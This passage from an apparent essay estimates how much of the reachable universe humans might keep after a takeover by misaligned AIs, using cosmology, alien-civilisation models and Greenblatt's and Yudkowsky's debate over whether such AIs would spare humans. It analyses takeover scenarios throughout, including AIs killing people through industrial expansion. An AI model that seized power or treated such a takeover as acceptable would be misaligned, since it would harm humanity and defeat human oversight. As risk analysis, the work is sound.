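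The collectors could still supply the launch energy in about 50 years. Fuel would be a bigger problem, because the probes would need around two thousand times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg expect to find in Mercury. If the probes travelled at a quarter of the speed of light instead, the same poor rocket would need a launch mass of only about 12 tonnes, but they could reach at most one in 64 of the galaxies that light can, or about 300 million. The objection therefore affects how much of the region a civilisation could settle more than whether it could leave the Local Group.

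Probes might be able to slow down in other ways, such as by braking against the magnetic field of the target galaxy. The expansion of space could also slow probes bound for the most distant galaxies, if their senders were willing to wait. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge the problem of slowing down, and they also worry about dust. The number of probes needed per galaxy rises exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. At 99% of light speed, ten times as much dust would raise the number needed for the furthest galaxies from about thirty to about 700 trillion. Dust would be less dangerous to slower probes, because each grain would hit them with less energy.

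The paper shows that energy and raw materials probably wouldn't stop a civilisation whose machines could work after a billion years in space and fit a whole industrial base into a 30-gram object. Nobody has shown that machines could do either. The result matters for takeover because humans or misaligned AIs in control of one solar system would need nothing more from Earth.

### The cost of delay

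The reachable region is currently losing around three galaxies a year. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years and is shrinking by about one light year per year. The fraction of volume lost is three times the fraction of radius lost, so the region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year.

Ord gives the following losses for longer delays.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
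|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be within reach. The region that slower spacecraft can reach shrinks in the same proportion, so their percentages are nearly the same, except in the last row.

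Losing three galaxies a year to delay is a vast loss by ordinary standards, but a tiny part of the total. Whether it is worth accepting depends on what a civilisation gains by waiting. The size of the human share depends more on who sets out first than on the delay. If AIs held the solar system for a thousand years before people overthrew them, humans would lose only about one part in 5 million of the galaxies to the delay itself. But if the AIs had launched probes in the meantime, humans might lose all the rest as well. Sandberg notes that a group with a head start can settle places that a later group travelling at the same speed could never reach. He also assumes that nobody can take resources from those who have already claimed them, because the defenders could destroy the resources first.

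### How many lives could these resources support?

Ord estimates that the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, the Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and all the stars in the reachable region together emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Humans who kept only the Earth would therefore have about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that starlight, and even the Sun's whole output would be only 10⁻²⁰ of it.

Starlight may be a poor guide to the total energy available, however. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. But 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to collect.

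Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live at one time in the Virgo Supercluster alone, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars. If each star supports ten billion people, the total is 10²³. He also made an estimate for human minds running on computers. He assumed that a star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could power 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.

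A later estimate by Bostrom covers the reachable universe. Its upper figure is 10²⁰ stars, roughly the number that coasting probes could reach at 99% of light speed. If a tenth of those stars have a habitable planet, and each planet supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, with each person living a hundred years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives on each planet, including Earth, and 10³⁵ in total. Using the 2 × 10²¹ stars that Gott and colleagues estimate would make the total twenty times larger. For minds running on computers, Bostrom's later figure is 10⁵⁸ lives.

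The estimates of 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸ lives use about the same number of stars but differ in what people would do with each one. The higher estimate requires that computers can run human minds and that those minds have lives in the same sense we do, which many philosophers doubt. Both give the number of lives the resources could support if people used them for that purpose. They are not forecasts, because a civilisation might prefer fewer people with more resources each, or leave most of the galaxies as they are.

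A civilisation could do even more computing, by a large factor, if it waited for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and Ord calculates that it will cool to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years. If there were no other limits, a civilisation that saved its energy until then could do around 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. Ord treats this only as an upper bound, because computers may not be able to work in such cold, and he notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting helps. Waiting would increase what humans and AIs could each do with their resources by the same factor, so it wouldn't change the human share.

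### If dark energy changes

All these distances depend on the assumption that dark energy keeps the same density for ever. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is exactly −1. Ord reports that measurements put w within about 10% of that value, and warns that a different kind of dark energy could change his results completely.

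Ord is right that any constant value of w between −1 and −1/3 still limits the number of galaxies in reach. The scale factor eventually grows as a power of time, t^p, with p = 2 / [3(1 + w)]. When w is below −1/3, p is greater than 1, so the integral of dt / t^p, which determines how far light can travel, stays finite. Davis's condition for an event horizon, that the expansion becomes at least exponential in the long run, is therefore stricter than necessary. The limit would be farther out than at w = −1, though. With w at −0.9 and Ord's other figures unchanged, the radius is about 19 billion light years, which would put around 60% more galaxies within reach.

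If w were above −1/3, the expansion would slow down, and travellers could reach any galaxy given enough time. Ord doubts that this would give them unlimited resources, since most matter may have decayed before they arrived, and other civilisations would have claimed some of the rest. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms in a "Big Rip", leaving much less time to use any resources. Davis considers this unlikely, because such universes appear to be theoretically unstable.

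There is some evidence that dark energy is not constant. Davis mentions hints from 2024 in data from a survey of exploding stars and from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. The DESI data suggest that dark energy has been getting weaker. A larger set of results in 2025 pointed the same way, but did not reach the level of certainty that physicists normally require for a discovery.

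The effect on the limit depends on how dark energy behaves in the future, which past observations can't determine. Researchers often fit the data with the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is today's value of w and a is the size of the universe relative to today. In the DESI fits, w₀ is above −1 and wₐ is negative. If both were −0.8, for example, w would rise above −1/3 by the time the universe was 1.6 times its present size. If the formula continued to hold, dark energy would then fade away and there would be no event horizon. But the formula is a simple description of how w has changed so far, and there is no particular reason to trust it for the next hundred billion years.

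Dark energy might instead weaken for a while and then settle at a lower level. If its density halved now and then stayed constant, the reachable region would have a radius of about 22 billion light years and contain about two and a half times as many galaxies. The estimate of 20 billion galaxies would then be too low, and humans who kept only the Earth would have an even smaller share of the total.

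## How much of that region might belong to other civilisations?

Other civilisations may also be spreading through space. Anything they control lies outside R, because they don't descend from life on Earth. AIs that seized all the power of earth-originating civilisation would still have no power over a galaxy that aliens had settled first.

Suppose a rival civilisation's home is 4 billion light years away, and its probes have already come 2 billion light years towards us. If ours leave now and travel at the same speed, the two frontiers will meet 1 billion light years from Earth. If rivals stopped us at that distance in every direction, anyone from Earth could settle only about 4.5 million of the 20 billion galaxies that light could reach. This assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, but neighbours might instead fight over galaxies or trade them.

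Nobody has seen another civilisation, so all estimates of how much of the region others might claim rest on indirect arguments. They range from almost none of it to nearly all of it.

### The Fermi paradox

There are so many planets that alien civilisations seem likely, yet we see no sign of them. This is the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it comes from false precision. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by the fraction of stars with planets, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and so on. They often get a large total by using a single best guess for each factor, even though some of the factors are uncertain by many powers of ten.

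For example, suppose there are 10²⁰ suitable planets. Civilisations might arise on one planet in a thousand or on one in 10³⁰, and we think the two rates are equally likely. The expected number of civilisations is 5 × 10¹⁶, but there is still a 50% chance that there are none. Sandberg and colleagues replace the single guesses with ranges that reflect what scientists know, and find a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Tristan Cook reports their figure as 38% in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022).

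That probability doesn't take into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. Sandberg writes in his overview of the paper that this absence strengthens the case for rare life and for an early "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all lifeless matter from ever producing a civilisation that spreads. If we are alone, and no other civilisation appears later, R could include the entire reachable region.

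### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) concludes that other civilisations will take most of the region. Its argument starts from how early we seem to have appeared.

In some models of how civilisations arise, life has to pass several "hard steps" to reach our level. A hard step is an advance, perhaps the origin of life, that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ.

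Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of steps. On a planet that completes all the steps in time, each step takes the same share of the habitable period, on average, as the time left over at the end. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four steps, but life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate of n.

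If a planet's chance of producing a civilisation rises with the sixth power of the time it stays habitable, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is a million times more likely to produce one than a planet habitable for 5 billion. The smallest stars, red dwarfs, can shine for up to 20 trillion years. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future, whereas ours appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

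Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by the spread of "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they take, and keep it unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. Once these civilisations have filled the universe, no new civilisation can find itself in empty space as we do. A civilisation like ours therefore has to appear early, even if red dwarfs remain habitable for trillions of years.

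Apart from the power, the model needs only a rate of appearance and a speed. Hanson and colleagues get the rate by assuming that our date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. Because we see no grabby civilisations, Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light. If they expanded slowly, many would appear in the sky as patches far larger than the full Moon. If they expand nearly as fast as light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers in unoccupied space ever see one.

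On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. At the paper's density of galaxies, about 38 billion galaxies are within reach of light leaving Earth. If a civilisation from Earth controlled a number of galaxies in the same range, it would have less than 0.1% of those 38 billion, and less than 1% of the galaxies it could reach at half the speed of light.

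### Reasoning from our own existence

Estimates of the unclaimed share differ mainly because researchers disagree about what to infer from the fact that we exist. There are three common approaches.

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** You should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers who actually exist, called the reference class. This favours theories on which our situation is typical of the group, however large or small the group is.
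- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** You should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all possible observers. This favours theories in proportion to how many observers in our situation they predict, and so favours worlds where civilisations like ours are common.
- **Anthropic decision theory (ADT):** You don't raise the probability of a world because it contains more copies of you, but you choose as if deciding for all of them at once. If you want the greatest total good, you will then act as if SIA were true, because your choice has more effect where there are more copies.

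*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) combines SIA or ADT with the observation that we see no alien civilisations. Civilisations that travel at 80% of light speed could have reached us by now from about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets, but none has. If f is the chance that such a planet produces an intergalactic civilisation, the probability that none would have reached us is (1 − f) raised to the power 1.7 × 10¹⁶, which makes any f above about 10⁻¹⁵ very unlikely. SIA favours the largest values of f that are compatible with this observation, and the resulting median is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

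Finnveden then simulated how civilisations would spread until 60 billion years after the Big Bang. At the median value of f, probes from Earth arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they could reach. The average over all values of f is 5%, because Earth gets much more when civilisations are rarer. If nobody had left Earth, other civilisations would eventually have taken 64% of Earth's portion, and the remaining 36% would have stayed empty.

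The speed of travel makes little difference to these percentages if probes can regain their speed along the way. Probes that travel ten times as fast could have reached us from a thousand times the volume, so the silence implies that civilisations are a thousand times rarer. But Earth's reachable volume is also a thousand times larger, and the two effects cancel. With other assumptions about speed and when planets form, the portion that others would have taken ranges from 49% to 81%. A commenter on the post doubted the exact figures but not the general picture. Finnveden agreed that the exact distribution of f was doubtful, but was fairly willing to believe that others would occupy 30% to 95% of the space in our absence.

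Cook used a more detailed model with all three approaches. Under SIA, the region we could affect almost certainly contains other expanding civilisations. In the simulated world that best fits our observations, a civilisation from Earth would get about 0.1% of that region. Under SSA, with civilisations like ours as the reference class, there is about an 85% chance that the region will contain no other expanding civilisation. The average unclaimed share is then at least 85%, compared with Finnveden's 5%.

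This contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who Cook thinks also rely implicitly on SSA. A deadline makes our early date typical, but so does a universe in which planets never stay habitable for much longer than Earth. Cook finds that SSA favours the second explanation unless we are confident that long-lived planets can support advanced life. In one test, Cook started with only a 0.3% chance that planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, and the probability under SSA that we are alone in the observable universe was still 58%.

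Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps by treating Earth as typical of planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years, and then call humanity early compared with civilisations on all planets. If they used only the 5-billion-year planets throughout, humanity wouldn't be especially early. If they used all planets throughout and allowed very long-lived ones, the evidence would favour few hard steps, which would also make humanity less early.

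Some astronomers doubt that planets around red dwarfs are habitable, because these stars have violent flares and their planets always keep one side facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out advanced life only if it must develop much as it did on Earth, and that many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of the problems matter less. Better evidence about life around red dwarfs could therefore shift the SSA estimate a great deal, but would hardly affect the conclusion from SIA.

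All three approaches have serious problems. SSA depends on the choice of reference class, and there is no generally accepted way to choose one. SIA can make us very confident about physics without an experiment. In one thought experiment, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells physicists they need not test two theories, because one predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other and so is almost certainly true. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* uses the same reasoning to argue that life probably spreads between stars, since universes where this is possible would contain a billion times as many civilisations. Anyone who finds that argument unconvincing has reason to doubt the 5% estimate too. ADT avoids such claims about probability, but the actions it recommends depend on ethics. Cook finds that someone who cares about average rather than total welfare should mostly act as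 if we are alone.

### What searches could show

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord 2021) shows that if civilisations expand fast, seeing no sign of them is weak evidence of their absence. In the paper's model, the average number of expanding civilisations that we could in principle see is proportional to 1 − v³, where v is their expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. This factor is about 0.88 at half the speed of light and 0.03 at 99%. It falls with speed because many of the civilisations close enough to be visible would already have reached us.

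SIA also affects how fast we should expect anyone to travel. Slower expansion leaves more empty space in which civilisations like ours can appear, so under SIA we should divide our initial probability for each speed by the cube of that speed, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If we initially think the maximum practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of light speed, SIA makes us 99.9% confident that it is 10%. At that speed, a civilisation from Earth could reach only about 20 million galaxies, even with no rivals.

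A perfect search that found no other civilisations would exactly cancel this shift. Under SIA, if civilisations expand slowly, they are probably common, and we should be able to see them. Olson and Ord do not estimate what fraction of expanding civilisations astronomers would have noticed by now. Cook mentions a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight.

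Under SIA, we should also lower our estimate of q, the chance that a civilisation at our stage will expand across the cosmos. We divide the initial probability of each value of q by that value and rescale, so someone who initially thought 50% and 1% equally likely should become 98% confident in 1%. No search for other civilisations can reverse this update, but successfully starting to expand would. Olson and Ord find that we should be similarly pessimistic about every independent obstacle that all civilisations face, including the risk of extinction.

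But Cook explicitly counts an AI that destroys its makers and then expands through space as a grabby civilisation. The argument therefore raises the probability of extinction without a successor, or of a takeover by AIs that don't expand, but doesn't directly raise the probability of a takeover by AIs that do.

Olson and Ord treat their prediction about speed as a test of SIA and their model of the universe. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, at least one of the two is wrong, and the gloomy conclusion about survival loses its support.

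### If others claim 90% of the region

Suppose that light-speed travel is possible and that other civilisations will take 18 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies whatever anyone on Earth does. R is then at most 2 billion galaxies, a tenth of what it would be without those civilisations. If misaligned AIs take over and leave humans one galaxy, the human share of R is one part in 2 billion. That share is ten times larger than it would be with no aliens, though humans have one galaxy in both cases.

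Suppose instead that the AIs give humans a fixed proportion of the galaxies they settle, say one in a million. Humans would get 20,000 galaxies if there are no aliens, and 2,000 if aliens take 90% of the region. Humans' share is one millionth in both cases, but they get a tenth as many galaxies in the second.

Rivals therefore increase the human share only if humans keep the same number of galaxies while the total shrinks. Even then, the fraction that humans lose barely changes. If they keep one galaxy out of 2 billion, they still lose more than 99.9999999%. The absolute loss falls a lot, because humans would never have had the other 18 billion galaxies even without a takeover.

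### Who uses the region after extinction or takeover

Finnveden's averages also show what would happen to Earth's portion if humans never claimed it. Expanding at 80% of light speed, a civilisation from Earth could reach about 10 billion galaxies if it had no rivals. With rivals, it would reach 5% of them, or about 500 million, before any other civilisation. The table shows how many million of these galaxies each party would eventually use, excluding any small holding that humans keep after a takeover.

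| What happens on Earth | Humans | AIs from Earth | Aliens | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans expand | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction with no successor | 0 | 0 | 320 | 180 |
| Takeover by AIs that expand | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover by AIs that stay in the solar system | 0 | 0 | 320 | 180 |

If a pandemic killed every human and left no machines able to carry on, aliens would take most of the galaxies that humans would have settled, but perhaps only after billions of years, and stars would burn unused in the meantime. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* uses the name "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" for the claim that spacefaring civilisations will take most resources whether or not humanity becomes one. Maxime Riche points to an evaluation whose title puts the share of our cosmic resources that others would recover at 84% or more, compared with Finnveden's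 64%.

AIs that took over and expanded would occupy the 320 million galaxies that aliens would otherwise have reached and the 180 million that would otherwise have stayed empty. Finnveden thinks a misaligned AI would probably colonise space.

If AIs took over but stayed in the solar system and stopped humans from leaving it, distant galaxies would have the same fate as they would after extinction. Earth-originating civilisation would survive, but R would be tiny. If the AIs let humans keep the Earth, humans would receive about half a billionth of the civilisation's starlight. If the AIs expanded instead, the Earth would receive only about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ of the civilisation's starlight. Humans would have the same resources in both cases, but their share would be vastly larger in the first.

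Humans miss out on about 500 million galaxies in all three cases. The cases differ for anyone who also cares what happens to the galaxies afterwards. Someone who values alien use as much as human use would count only the 180 million empty galaxies as lost after extinction, or 36% of the total. They would count all 500 million as lost to expanding AIs if the AIs did nothing worthwhile with them, and none if the AIs used them as well as humans would have.

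If there are no other civilisations and humans go extinct, all 10 billion galaxies stay empty for ever, unless intelligent life evolves again on Earth or arises elsewhere in time to reach them. The same is true if the AIs stay in the solar system. If the AIs expand, they could take all 10 billion, since there would be no aliens to stop them.

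## What would humans keep if they survived an AI takeover?

If misaligned AIs took over and expanded into space, surviving humans would keep whatever the AIs left them, which might be a bunker, the Earth, the solar system or a galaxy. Their share could hardly be much more than 1% of the reachable universe, because a takeover gives AIs effectively all the power.

### A ladder of shares

The shares below assume that the AIs eventually control 20 billion galaxies containing 10²¹ stars, an average of 50 billion stars per galaxy. The star total is the low end of Ord's range and doesn't account for aliens.

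The Earth's share depends on how much sunlight it catches. The Sun's light spreads out over a sphere, which has a radius of 150 billion metres by the time the light reaches us. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6.4 million metres, so it catches

π(6.4 × 10⁶)² / [4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, a little under half a billionth. If every star counts equally, the Sun is one part in 10²¹ of the total, and the Earth's share is 4.5 × 10⁻³¹.

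| What humans keep | Calculation | Human share, s |
|---|---|---|
| Enough energy for 8 billion human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ W ÷ (4 × 10²⁶ W × 10²¹) | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| The Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| The solar system | 1 ÷ 10²¹ | 10⁻²¹ |
| One star for each of 8 billion people | 8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10²¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| One average galaxy | 1 ÷ (2 × 10¹⁰) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 200 million galaxies | 2 × 10⁸ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁰) | 10⁻², or 1% |

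The first row allows 100 watts per person, about what a human body uses. This figure is a bare minimum, since growing food takes far more energy from sunlight than the food contains.

Humans who held the solar system would have about 2 billion times as much as if they held only the Earth. An average galaxy would give them 50 billion times as much as the solar system, and 1% of the total would give them 200 million times as much as a galaxy. Holding everything would give them only 100 times as much as holding 1%.

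The Earth's share in the table is a tenth of the 5 × 10⁻³⁰ that Ord's figures for starlight give. The Sun is much brighter than a typical star, so all the stars in reach together shine only as brightly as 10²⁰ Suns. If mass matters more than light, the Earth's share is larger. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, and Ord puts the average star at half the Sun's mass, so the Earth has about 6 × 10⁻²⁷ of the mass in stars. If there are 10²³ stars, the top of Ord's range, the Earth and the solar system each have a hundredth of their share in the table. None of these changes brings the Earth close to the next rung.

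Humans who kept the Milky Way would keep a larger share than the table suggests for one galaxy. By Ord's figures, the Milky Way gives off about a billionth of the starlight within reach, 20 times as much as an average galaxy.

The table also doesn't account for how long each holding would last. The Earth will become uninhabitable long before the smallest stars burn out, so people who could never leave it would have a share even smaller than 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ over all time, unless the AIs helped them survive there.

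### What it would cost AIs to spare humans

Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that AIs with effectively all the power and no motivation to keep humans alive would kill everyone. The most likely cause would be industrial growth, as the AIs boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But he thinks keeping humans alive would take so few resources that a very slight motivation could be enough for the AIs to do it.

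Keeping humans alive would reduce the AIs' resources mainly by delaying their expansion. The AIs could build at full speed until they had enough factories to make shelters, then move people into the shelters and resume building. Greenblatt expects this to slow their expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could ultimately reach.

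Ord's figures support this. Each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable region out of range, or three to four galaxies. A month's delay would lose 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the region, or about a third of a galaxy. The AIs would have to wait five years to lose a billionth. They would also waste some starlight while they waited, but a year's light is a tiny fraction of what the stars will emit over their lives.

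Saving the Earth as well as its people would delay the AIs longer, because they would have to do more of their building in space. Greenblatt thinks the delay would be under three years, and probably under one, so the AIs would again lose less than a billionth of their resources. If they kept people only as uploads, they might lose a trillionth, which corresponds to a delay of less than two days. That figure looks doubtful, because Greenblatt says in the comments that collecting and scanning everyone would cause a delay comparable to moving them into shelters.

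If the AIs wait a year and leave humans the Earth, they give up 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total and humans get 4.5 × 10⁻³¹. The AIs' loss is about 4 × 10²⁰ times as large as the humans' share, because nearly all of the loss consists of galaxies that move out of reach while the AIs wait.

Once AIs have accepted such a delay, they could be far more generous while giving up almost nothing extra. Greenblatt points out that giving humans a whole star after the first few decades would take much less from the AIs than the delay. A star is 10⁻²¹ of the total, about as much as the AIs would lose by waiting a sixth of a millisecond. An average galaxy is as much as they would lose by waiting three months. The AIs would give up so little either way that whether survivors live in a bunker or own a solar system depends on what the AIs want for them.

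These calculations apply to patient AIs that don't especially want resources near the Earth. Others might lose more than a millionth of what they care about by waiting a month, although they would also have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that any AI that stopped to build shelters would lose much of its share to the rest. Or an AI might never get round to building them. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even cheap ones. A commenter adds that an AI might care about animals as well as people, in which case it would have to preserve whole ecosystems.

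### How many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, and that there is a 25% chance of extinction. He bases these guesses on three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die, including the cases of extinction; about 30% of people die on average |
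| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance that many die |

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive. He gives a 20% chance that impatience, racing or error makes a slight motivation useless, which leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that humans survive. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping humans alive. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more.

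Greenblatt is much less sure how many people the takeover itself would kill. It could be most people or almost nobody. Weak AIs would have more reason to kill, because humans could still fight back, and failed takeover attempts might also kill many people. One commenter thinks almost any AI short of total dominance would benefit from removing humans as a threat, for example with an engineered virus once it had enough robots. Greenblatt replies that human coups often kill surprisingly few people, and that an AI able to build up its power slowly might gain nothing from killing people except their resistance.

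The third cause is the least likely. AIs might end up with strong preferences about humans because humans feature so heavily in their training, or someone might threaten to harm humans as part of a bargain.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which fits his overall figure. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the average death toll.

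He became somewhat less optimistic in the comments, putting the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If the second figure also refers to industrial expansion, as the context suggests, it replaces the 15% in the table, and the total chance of extinction rises to about a third.

He also divided the motivation to spare humans into two parts. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to use more than one part in 10 billion of their resources to keep humans alive, which would cover a six-month delay. He gave a 75% chance that trade with outside parties would give them enough reason to spare humans, assuming that the AIs care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent and those assumptions always held,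 the chance of at least one applying would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he accepts that the motives are correlated, and the assumptions may fail, so the combined chance should be lower.

### Is slight caring enough?

Greenblatt accepts that humans would not be safe just because sparing them would take few resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues the same in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replying to people who think AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sunlight by leaving a hole for the Earth. But Yudkowsky points out that the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault wouldn't give you $77 just because he can afford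 to.

Yudkowsky uses the analogy to show only that the size of the solar system makes no difference unless AIs care about humans. He doesn't use it to show that they won't care. If they did care, they wouldn't need a large solar system to keep humans alive, because eight billion human bodies run on 800 billion watts, about one part in 250,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

He also doubts that humans could earn their sunlight by working for the AIs. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker country's labour is worth more to the stronger one than its land. Once cars could do the work of horses, owners sent many horses to the glue factory because the horses' work no longer paid for their hay.

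Nate Soares, also of MIRI, explains in *But why would the AI kill us* why an AI that was truly indifferent to humans would destroy all sentient life from Earth. Greenblatt agrees, but he disagrees with Soares about how likely AIs are to be indifferent and what would happen if they cared slightly about humans.

"Caring slightly" can mean two very different things. Let x be the resources that an AI spends on its main goals, y the resources it spends on humans, and w a tiny number such as one billionth. The AI might try to maximise

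(1 − w) log x + w log y.

It would then spend exactly a fraction w of its resources on humans, however rich it became. Or it might try to maximise

(1 − w) x + w y.

In that case it would spend nothing on humans, because every unit of resources would achieve more elsewhere.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks the second kind of caring is the natural default. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that liked the idea of a preserved Earth might still prefer an extra galaxy.

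Greenblatt replies that he means the first kind. An AI that cares slightly, in his sense, would give a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive even after learning how much it could do with those resources. He thinks people often behave like this. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth, or a planet of aliens, to gain one more galaxy.

The commenter calls this scope insensitivity, the human habit of caring about a large quantity roughly as much as a small one, and doubts that a superintelligence would share it. Another commenter estimates that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for a second could instead perform 10³⁹ computer operations, as many as all existing computers would perform in 3 billion years. Greenblatt replies that he suspects humans wouldn't destroy a planet of aliens, against the aliens' wishes, to turn it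 into computers. He thinks AIs could plausibly have similar respect for creatures that already exist.

An AI might also place a fixed value on human lives, whatever its total resources. A reader on Redwood Research's site argues that such an AI would accept a slower expansion to avoid killing people. In the reader's example, killing one person is as bad as losing 1 unit of value and a star is worth 1,000 units, so killing 8 billion people would be as bad as losing 8 million stars. But a year's delay would lose about 200 billion stars, so this AI would wait only about 20 minutes to save everyone, and people would die if saving them took longer. A fixed value on human lives can protect people only if it is very large by human standards.

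That reader gives a 1% chance that training would make AIs care in this way, and at most a 10–15% chance that they would have any reason to spare humans. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% in his method would give a nearly 90% chance that industrial expansion kills most people or everyone. Greenblatt's conclusion that extinction is unlikely therefore depends heavily on this one guess.

Humans are the only intelligent species we can observe, and their treatment of weaker creatures gives some support to each side. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that humans spend far more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures, so it would be odd to feel confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. Soares doubts that humans care in the required way. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could use the same $5 to help the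 fish grow into creatures capable of friendship. An AI might likewise prefer an "improved" humanity to the existing one. Christiano replies that ordinary people try something else when they find that those they are trying to help hate the help.

On Greenblatt's reading of slight caring, an AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humans could spend 20 galaxies on them. A year's delay would use up about four, so the AI could give humans the other 16. Humans would end up in a bunker only if the AI wanted them to survive but didn't care how much they had. If it wanted them to flourish, they might get several galaxies and still hold less than a billionth of the total.

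### Payment from outside

AIs that don't care about humans might keep some alive because others would give them something in return. The AIs could meet aliens who would trade resources for living humans. They might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, humans in another branch of the universe who had built well-behaved AIs might devote some of their resources to what the AIs here want, if those AIs spare humans.

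Greenblatt thinks the prospect of other civilisations trading with the AI to spare humans is a somewhat stronger reason for hope than kindness. Sparing humans would take so few resources that only a tiny fraction of all civilisations would need to care. The reader on Redwood's site puts the chance that trade with aliens would save us at only 5–10%, and the chance that trade with other human branches would do so at 1%, since those branches may be too rare to have much to offer.

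Even a successful bid might not give humans what they want. Some aliens might pay for a free society with its own star, while others might want an unaltered copy in storage or a pleasant zoo. One commenter points out that stored uploads would suit the widest range of buyers, which gives the AIs a reason to scan people now and decide later what to do with them. Greenblatt would count uploads that nobody ever runs as dead.

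### Survival without power as the likeliest outcome

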